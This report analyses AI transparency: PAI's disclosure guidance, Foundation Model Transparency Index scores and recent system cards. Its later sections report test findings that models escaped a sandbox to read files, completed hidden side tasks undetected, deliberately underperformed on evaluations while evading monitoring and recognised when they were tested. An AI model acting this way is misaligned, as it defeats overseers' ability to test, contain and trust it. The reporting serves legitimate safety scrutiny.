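Another difficulty is that the relevant data is spread across many organisations. Suppose a bank builds a customer service assistant on another company's model, and the assistant treats some customers unfairly. A customer has to notice the problem and tell the bank, which has to check the complaint and pass it to the model provider. The provider then has to work out whether its model was the cause. The bank may be unable to share the conversations because they contain personal data, and its contract with the provider may not cover such reports.

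This is a serious obstacle for models that other companies build into their products. It is much less of one for ChatGPT, because OpenAI provides both the model and the application. Privacy is still a concern there, but aggregate figures reveal far less than individual conversations. PAI also found in 2026 that providers hosting their own services could study usage without compromising privacy.

Companies also have reasons to withhold information. Usage data could help their competitors, and a published list of incidents could expose them to legal scrutiny. A company that reports its failures may also look worse than one that hides them. This last reason probably best explains why, in the surveys, companies shared information on productive uses much more readily than information on harm. Better templates alone wouldn't change these incentives.

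Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that policymakers may need to require disclosure where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. They point to the EU's rules for online platforms and search engines, which already require companies to publish transparency reports with figures such as users per country. They also want AI incidents to be collected and analysed in one place, much as an American system does for car crashes by sampling police reports. They proposed that governments commit to funding this work by September 2025, draw up plans for monitoring incidents by March 2026 and extend the monitoring to usage of the riskiest or most capable models by March 2027. The first two dates have passed, and in its April 2026 survey PAI still found that the public did not know how common serious incidents were.

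For open models, the obstacle is partly technical, because the provider can't log the use of downloaded copies. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest research on digital fingerprints to help trace a model and its outputs, and they want hosting services and application developers to share what they can see. In 2026, Partnership on AI found that the scientific and policy guidance for reporting on open models was hard to put into practice, and that this reduced reporting.

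## What independent scoring of developers shows

PAI's surveys measured how far companies had adopted practices that PAI itself recommends. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent. Academic researchers score AI companies on how much they disclose. The index began in October 2023, the same month as PAI's guidance, but it has no tiers, and the researchers ask every company the same 100 questions.

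In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. Few of them disclosed the facts on PAI's key ingredient list, especially compute and training data.

### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Stanford University (2025). Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the project. The project's website lists a five-member advisory board that includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

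The researchers are more independent of the companies than PAI is, but not fully independent. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM ranked first in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* states that these ties did not affect the results. One researcher took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The team publishes the reason for each score, so readers can check for favouritism.

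Of the 100 questions, which the researchers call indicators, 34 are about the resources that went into the model, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about how people use it. Each is worth one point, with no partial credit. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

The tests are much more exact than PAI's wording. To earn the point for training compute, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit and explain how it measured compute. For "basic model properties", it must disclose the model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic disclosed only the inputs and outputs, got no point and asked the researchers to split the indicator up. The request is fair, because a company that discloses four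 of the five properties gets the same score as one that discloses none.

The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report on their main model, and seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers then compiled reports on six other important companies from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

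Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of the gap exists because a company can publish new facts in its report, which the researchers could never have found by searching. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or open weights, where the scores were 4.6 and 3.5 points. A low score for xAI or Mistral may therefore partly reflect the company's decision not to participate.

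The researchers may also have missed some public information. They used an AI agent as a second searcher, and it found relevant material that the human team had overlooked on about 13 indicators per company. Companies could also correct their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

### The December 2025 scores

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
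| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
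| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

IBM's score is the highest in the index's history. It earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they disclose about use, and scores for several indicator groups in that area range from 0% to 100%.

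No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index seems to have come out by early December 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* appeared in a journal in 2026, but its scores are still for models that were current in May 2025. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns companies' model documents into trading cards for comparison, covers models as recent as Claude Mythos 5.1.

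### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed most of the indicators, so the drop does not necessarily mean that developers became less transparent. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, in which the average was 37. For 2025, the team introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged.

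Many of the revised indicators are harder to satisfy. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

The change in companies probably matters even more. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their scores fell by only five or six points on average. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged under 22 points. The top scorer of 2024, with 85 points, was not in the 2025 edition. So about two thirds of the 17-point drop comes from scoring a different set of companies.

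Even the average for the nine obscures large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. For Mistral, the researchers this time scored a closed model instead of an open one and had to write the report themselves.

Individual answers give better evidence of decline. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its compute and its energy use. Meta had stated how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. These companies disclosed less on the same subjects, though a few examples can't show how large the overall decline was.

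### How many companies disclose each key ingredient

The table pairs each item on PAI's list with the closest indicator in the index, because the researchers did not design the index to test PAI's guidance. The table also includes evaluations, which PAI asks for elsewhere in the public report.

| PAI's item | Closest indicator | Companies that earned the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Amount used in the final training run | 2 of 13 (15%) |
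| Parameters | Basic model properties, including size | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Architecture | Enough detail for others to build the model | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Training data | Size of the data | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Training data | Main sources of licensed data | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Evaluations | Results of capability tests at release | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| Evaluations | Results of risk tests at release | 4 of 13 (31%) |
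| Evaluations | Effect of safeguards | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The figure of six for basic properties follows from the percentages the researchers published for each company. It may understate how many companies disclosed parameter counts, because a company was counted only if it also disclosed all the other basic properties.

Most of the disclosure on size and architecture comes with open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can see how large it is and how it is built. All five companies that earned the point for detailed architecture had released their weights. Of the eight companies with closed models, only Writer earned the points for compute, basic properties or data size. PAI's list would be most useful for closed models, because outsiders have no other way to get these facts, and seven of the eight companies disclosed almost none of them.

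The scores for training data are a hard test of PAI's guidance, which asks only for a "training data approach". In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI wrote that its data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. The researchers thought this too unclear to earn the point for methods of acquiring data. Anthropic got that point for a fuller description that covered its web crawler and the data it had generated itself, though both answers would probably satisfy PAI.

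Evaluations look much better, mainly because nearly every company publishes test results that make its model look capable. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat these tests. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data.

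The index has no indicator for a pre-systems card or a human rights assessment, both of which PAI asks for. It does cover usage, and no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model, which fits what PAI found in its surveys.

### Frontier developers and smaller firms

Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score of 38 points was close to the other eight companies' average of 42, but the two groups disclosed different things.

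| Disclosure | Forum members (5) | Other companies (8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 0 | 2 |
| Basic model properties | 1 | 5 |
| Size of training data | 1 | 4 |
| Results of risk tests | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of safeguards | 2 | 1 |

The large frontier developers disclose fewer ingredients than other developers do. Of the five, only Meta, which releases its weights, disclosed any of the ingredients in the table. The five are at least as open about risk as other developers, and PAI's guidance for frontier models has a similar balance between ingredients and risk.

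A company's customers may explain the pattern better than its size alone does. IBM is very large, while Midjourney, which disclosed nothing about its data or compute, is small. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask the developer questions. With only 13 companies, though, nobody can separate the effect of customers from the effect of being at the frontier.

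The companies differed in how they explained withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary and it wanted to "protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, arguing that figures for compute and parameters, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. OpenAI mostly wrote "Not disclosed" on data and compute in its report.

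PAI's harm exception would not cover Anthropic's reason, and it would cover only the security part of Google's. Their answers support the suspicion that companies often keep what goes into their models secret for commercial reasons. Limiting the exception to harm would not change that unless someone enforced the limit.

### Reporting on bias, the environment and labour

The index has only a few indicators for effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers these effects in more detail and across many more models. It uses 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 were developers' comparisons of their own models with other companies' models.

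They scored the sources with one standard scheme on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the labour of people who label data and moderate content

They also recorded each model's year, region, developer and openness. They did not score effects that depend on how someone deploys a model, such as job losses.

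Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. This division of work suits bias testing fairly well, because university researchers can test a chatbot for stereotypes without the company's help.

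Outsiders can't measure the energy a training run used or find out what a contractor paid the people who labelled the data, because only the company has those facts. In the index, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. IBM and Meta were the only big American technology companies to disclose any, and Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of emissions. On labour, Stanford CRFM notes that Anthropic described protections for data workers but not their pay, so it did not earn the point.

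Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers at companies and nonprofits, and found that disclosures only developers can make often lose priority unless they help get a product adopted or a regulation requires them. This fits the high scores of companies that sell to businesses. It also suggests that a voluntary guideline will work least well when developers lack these incentives, which is when the public most depends on it.

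The study's researchers searched for outside papers only from 2024 onward, so they can't compare changes in outside work and developers' reporting over the whole period. Their numerical data also excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because these mostly cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. So a decline in reporting on bias doesn't mean that developers reported less about every kind of risk. One researcher, Kevin Klyman, worked on both this study and the index, so the two are not entirely separate.

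### What a point is worth

A point on the index means that a company disclosed something. The researchers did not check whether the disclosure was true. For instance, IBM reported that building its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, which nobody outside IBM can easily confirm.

Companies can also earn the same point for very different answers. A company that can't measure its energy use because its cloud provider won't share the data still gets the point if it explains what is missing and why. AI21 Labs's score did not change when it went from giving exact numbers for two kinds of chip to saying it had used "about 1,500 processors".

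A fixed list also misses disclosures that nobody thought to ask about. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI has published much more than Anthropic about its products' effects on users' mental health, but no indicator covers this.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses expert judgment in its AI Safety Index. Cumming (2025) explains in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that a panel of experts assesses eight companies' safety practices, and that information sharing is only one of the areas it considers. Experts can judge whether a practice is good, which a count of disclosures doesn't measure. But another panel might judge differently, whereas two people can usually agree on whether a company published its training compute.

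### One list or several

The main argument for a single list is that it makes companies comparable. A journalist can see that IBM disclosed its compute and Google did not, without deciding whether their models belong in the same category or trusting the companies' own classifications. Public rankings may also pressure companies to disclose more. Amazon's score rose from 12 points in 2023 to 39 in 2025, and AI21 Labs' from 25 to 66, although some of their new disclosures may have resulted more from the researchers' requests than from the ranking.

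The argument for tiers is that some disclosures matter much more for some models than for others. The index awards one point for an organisation chart and one point for the results of a company's risk tests. Writer scored 26 points more than Anthropic, but Anthropic published risk results at release and Writer did not. A business choosing a supplier may reasonably prefer Writer's kind of openness, but someone worried about biological weapons would much rather have the risk results, particularly for the more capable model. Midjourney's image generator also has the same total score as Grok 3, a general chatbot that could be misused in quite different ways.

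Tiers can also spare small developers unnecessary work. Answering 100 questions takes weeks and involves several teams, which is a lot to ask of a small company that makes a music generator. This argument is weaker for the companies that disclose the least, because they are also among the richest.

Because the researchers publish every answer, readers can partly correct for equal weighting by counting only the indicators they care about. PAI's guidance is harder for outsiders to fix because its wording is too loose to score. Even a well-designed tier would not help much if two people could read the same system card and disagree about whether it met the guideline.

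The two approaches would work better together. Every provider could answer a short common list of questions about compute, size, data and evaluations, with criteria as exact as the index's. Providers of more capable models would answer further questions about dangerous abilities, safeguards and misuse. PAI's public report could serve as the common list if PAI replaced "can include" with definite questions.

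## Recent system cards compared with the guidance item by item

The latest index scores are for models that were current in May 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released new generations, with long documents about them. The cards Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 cover most of what PAI asks for on testing and risk, but very little of what it asks for on how the companies made the models. They also deal at length with subjects PAI never specified, such as whether a model can hide what it is doing from its developers.

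### From GPT-4 to the 2026 cards

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before PAI released the guidance. The card, about 60 pages long, covered risks including harmful advice, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and effects on jobs. More than 50 outside experts helped test the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later spun off as METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

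OpenAI was therefore already describing its tests, while sharing little about what went into its models, before PAI's guidance existed. If a 2026 card does the same, the guidance may not have influenced it.

Anthropic's system cards have become much longer. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The card for Opus 4.6, published three months later, had 212, according to the blog post *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out by June 2026, had 319, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, was shorter, at roughly 210 pages.

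Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

| Subject | Pages |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends) | 49 |
| Capabilities | 40 |
| Catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's safety framework | 31 |
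| Model welfare (whether the model might have interests of its own) | 27 |
| Safeguards and harmful requests | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Safety of agents | 13 |
| Training data and process | Less than 1 |

Few members of the public will read a 200-page system card. Anthropic starts with a four-page summary, and OpenAI starts its GPT-6 Astra card with seven main points. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who regularly reviews system cards, skips the many parts that "look exactly the way you would expect". PAI recommended prioritizing the information users rely on, and the summaries do this fairly well.

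### Two cards against PAI's list

The table covers twelve items from Partnership on AI's list for frontier models with restricted access. The list fits both models because companies can use them through an API and they can act through tools. The marks for Claude are based on its system card's summary, introduction and full table of contents. The marks for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are based on its first five sections and the headings of the next four.

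| PAI's item | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Absent from the section on training | Absent from the section on training; OpenAI gave a number of chips elsewhere |
| Parameters | Absent from the section on training | Absent from the section on training |
| Architecture | Absent from the section on training | Absent from the section on training |
| Training data | Partly published: "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data | Partly published: "diverse datasets", with more in a separate document |
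| Benchmarks | Published | Published, many of them in the launch post |
| Foreseeable unintended uses | Published: tests cover malicious coding and influence campaigns | Published: tests cover fraud, violence and cyberattacks |
| Limitations | Published: "less honest under pressure" than recent models | Published: "monitorability has decreased" |
| Internal evaluations | Published | Published |
| External evaluations | Published: METR and others | Published: UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Gray Swan |
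| Red-team findings | Published | Published |
| Environmental and labour impacts | Mostly absent: a paragraph on crowd workers, no section on energy or jobs | No heading in the first nine sections |
| Downstream guidance | Partly published: usage rules, with developer guides elsewhere | No heading in the first nine sections |

Both companies published six of the twelve items, all about what the model can do, how people could misuse it and how it performed in tests. Counting all six as published is generous, because almost any serious set of results satisfies PAI's loose wording. A stricter reader who also required the test questions and code would mark several of them "partly published".

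Two cards are also a small sample, and both come from companies that publish more about safety than many others. The results could be very different for xAI or Midjourney.

Companies often publish unflattering limitations, which is a good sign that they don't use their system cards only for advertising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

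### The missing ingredients

Neither company explains in its training section why it leaves out compute, parameters and architecture, or says whether it thinks PAI's exception applies. The exception covers only information that could cause harm, but Anthropic calls its data "proprietary", which suggests a commercial reason.

Anthropic has left this gap before. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his comments on this part of the card "The Usual Model Training Summary" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

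Anthropic's disclosure on training data includes some useful facts about methods. Its web crawler follows website owners' instructions for crawlers and does not collect password-protected pages. The company also removes duplicates and filters the data, and it gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The disclosure omits the size of the dataset and the names of the private sources.

OpenAI's system cards now describe training data in less detail. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, listed public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The index's researchers had already judged a very similar description too unclear to earn a point. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions only "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information.

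A separate document now gives a fuller account of the training data. The day before it published the system card, OpenAI completed a summary required by EU law. That summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), covers the types and quantities of data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does the same for the Gemini 3 Pro family. People can therefore learn more about the data than the system card suggests, if they know to look for the summary.

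Outside the card, OpenAI also said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Outsiders can't calculate the total compute from that figure alone, because three months of training would use about three times as much as one month.

The lack of an environmental section in Anthropic's card is harder to justify under PAI's guidance, because reporting these impacts is a baseline practice and the harm exception doesn't cover them. An attacker would learn very little from total energy use. On labour, Anthropic promises "fair and ethical compensation" for the crowd workers who help train and test its models, but doesn't state what they earn. The card has no section on how AI affects jobs, but Anthropic publishes research on this separately, in its Economic Index.

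Guidance for developers is also outside the card. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* explains how the model differs from Opus 5 and how to write instructions for it, including for tasks that run unattended. Leaving this guidance out of the card is easier to justify, because developers need to consult it while they work, and a website suits that better than a 200-page report.

### How much outside testing tells the reader

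METR (2026) published the terms of its test of Claude Opus 5.5, although PAI doesn't ask for this. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The evaluators mainly examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI research, or would once the company had Opus 5.5. They did not assess whether the model was well aligned, and METR writes that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

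Anthropic's summary of the same card says external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own conclusion on AI research. This is accurate, but someone who reads only the summary could think METR had confirmed that the model stayed below Anthropic's threshold. METR calls its evaluation preliminary, and the details it published let readers judge how much weight to give it. PAI could easily add these details to its guidance, since they take only two or three sentences.

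Outside testers sometimes find things that the company might prefer not to report. During tests of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and says it included the finding in the system card "for transparency". Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, so outside findings like this one are a small part of the evidence.

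OpenAI's card also has a public change log, which PAI doesn't ask for. OpenAI corrected some of the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publication because it had set up the original test incorrectly. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted a test in which the model never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Without the dates in the change log, readers wouldn't know that this warning was missing at launch.

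### Google's report and an open-weight model

Google published a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in October 2026. A blog post on the subject, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is dated 13 October. The report's headings match PAI's items on internal tests, external tests and safeguards. The report has sections on independent testing for frontier risks in general and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and another on monitoring after launch.

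Google normally puts information about how it made a model in a shorter model card. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it included more information than before about the training dataset, distribution and intended uses. Google DeepMind's card for a robotics model (2026) has headings for architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and sustainability. These headings follow PAI's key ingredient list more closely than either card in the table does.

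Some headings in Google's robotics card have little information under them. Google names its own chips as the hardware, but for architecture it says the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and refers readers to that model's card. It also refers them there for most of the training data.

Mistral disclosed the number of parameters in Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads the weights can study the architecture. Mistral's description of its training hardware is also a better guide to compute than OpenAI's figure, because it includes the training time as well as the number of chips.

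Mistral publicly disclosed more about the first three ingredients than Anthropic or OpenAI did in their cards. This fits the index's results for open-weight models. However, Mistral scored only 18 points in the index, for an earlier closed model.

Open weights do not have the same effect on training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades the data summaries that companies publish under EU rules. It gave a C to the summary for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. According to AIAL's *Gemma 4*, Google lost points mainly because it gave high-level information where the template calls for more detail. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist wouldn't have required more detail than Google gave.

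### What the cards contain that PAI did not specify

**Results against thresholds.** PAI asks providers to look for dangerous capabilities, but doesn't set levels of danger or ask providers to say which level a model has reached. All three companies now have safety frameworks that do both. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 level, where a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, where it can replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon.

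OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released outside the company, according to the card Mowshowitz quotes.

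These statements are more useful than a list of test scores because reaching a level is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. But the company defines the levels and decides whether a model has reached them. In one test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but they show how much depends on the company's judgement even when there is a threshold.

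**Deception and sabotage.** OpenAI tests whether a model is honest with users when its search tool is broken, and whether it misleads them about coding work. Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while it appears to do its assigned work. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at doing this undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

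OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, good results anywhere in its system card may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

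A provider could therefore publish every item on PAI's list and still give a false picture of its model's safety. PAI asks providers to disclose the limitations and gaps of their evaluations, which could include deliberate underperformance by a model, but the 2023 guidance does not mention it. Adding it to the baseline disclosures for frontier models would now be sensible.

**Model welfare.** Anthropic's card has 27 pages on model welfare, covering interviews with the model, its preferences between tasks, and signs of distress in training and use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a "mildly positive" view of its circumstances, but the model often pointed out that training might have caused it to answer this way. PAI's guidance is about effects on people and has no item that covers model welfare. The card also includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of its alignment.

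### Safety frameworks in place of pre-systems cards

PAI wanted a plan for each frontier model before research began. It isn't clear whether any developer has published one. The closest public equivalents are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. These are standing safety policies for a series of models, so they exist before the company trains the next one.

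A framework serves part of the purpose of the pre-systems card. In it, the company states which dangers it will test for and what should happen if a model reaches a certain level, and readers can compare the later system card with the framework. The framework is also public, which PAI did not ask of the pre-systems card.

A framework doesn't normally describe the data planned for a particular model, the people who will develop it or every test it will undergo. Companies also change their tests from one model to the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, attacks that use hidden instructions to take over a model, because recent models do so well on them. That is a good reason, and OpenAI announced the change. But if a company dropped a test because the result was embarrassing, outsiders would have no earlier plan to compare with the system card.

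A plan written before training could not cover every test. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for Astra after training the model. It based one new test on an attack on the hosting company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. Nobody could have listed that test before the attack. PAI allowed for this by asking providers to update the pre-systems card. Dated updates would let readers see which tests came later and why.

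Anthropic has sometimes made a more specific promise. The change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to a commitment from the Opus 4.5 card, apparently to write reports on the risk of sabotage for "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, at least four days after the system card. Outsiders could check this commitment because it was public and covered a recognisable group of models.

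The change log also records that Anthropic first wrote "all future models" in the new card, then added "frontier" to match the original promise. The narrower wording gives the company more room to decide which models need a report.

### Late and missing documents

PAI lists the public report among its pre-deployment guidelines, so the report should be available when a model is released. Google did not meet this guideline with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that people could already use the model but Google had not published a model card for it. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses and to be transparent about risk assessments.

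A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The card came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the date in the first version's name, "Experimental (03-25)". *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences".

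Google's explanation addresses whether it tested the model, but people who used the model during those three weeks still couldn't see the results. PAI's categories depend on who can use a model, so calling it "experimental" or a "preview" doesn't postpone the public report, although a real research release has fewer guidelines.

Google disclosed in the delayed technical report that the Gemini 2.5 models use a sparse mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only parts of the model process each piece of text. Google had also updated the earlier model card by then. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explains in a footnote that the name now refers to a version from May and that the March version has a new name. Readers who had saved the first card could easily apply its results to the wrong model.

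The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and argued that it had no obligation to publish one, whereas Google accepted that obligation but was late in meeting it.

The companies have done better on timing with their main 2026 releases. OpenAI and Anthropic published the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on the days they released the models. Covering every version of a model is now a harder problem than timing. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI tests the Pro version of GPT-5.5 separately only when it judges that the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Otherwise, customers depend on OpenAI's judgment that results for the standard version also apply to the more expensive one.

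### Point releases

Companies now release small updates every few weeks, and a full card for each would be very repetitive. OpenAI uses addenda and appendices. It covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September 2026, then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for the two models' October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still has sections on training data, harmful requests, attacks, health, hallucinations and alignment.

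OpenAI also added an appendix for "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. The underlying model had not changed, but an agent that works continuously can cause different problems from a chatbot that responds only when prompted. PAI's rule on significant updates covers new risks as well as new capabilities, so adding the appendix makes sense.

Google relies more on references to older cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for acceptable uses, safety policies and the evaluation approach, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the 3.6 Flash card for the same subjects. Google reports new safety results for each version, but a business looking for the 3.8 Flash safety policy has to open at least three documents. One sentence in the 3.8 Flash card still refers to the acceptable usage of 3.7 Flash, probably because someone copied it.

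Repeating a page of policy would take Google almost no effort. PAI gives no advice on this, but it asks providers to revisit the guidelines after a significant update, which suggests that each card should at least make clear what has changed.

### Models for selected partners

Recent cases suggest that companies report publicly even on models they offer only to chosen partners, though they could argue that such models fall under closed development, which has no guideline on public reporting. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but covered it in the same public card as Fable 5. Anthropic explained that it expected the two to be similarly aligned because they are the same underlying model. Access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, but Bike4Mind notes that the card stayed public.

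OpenAI has done something similar with specialised models. According to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it published a system card with the model of that name, which finds and fixes security flaws, and invited organisations to apply for access. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model available only to trusted users. The addendum's headings include tests on virology and on how a coronavirus enters cells.

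Public documents are especially useful for models available only to partners, because most researchers can't test the models themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that, in November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos. Partner-only access may therefore also be a step towards wider release.

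### Use inside the company

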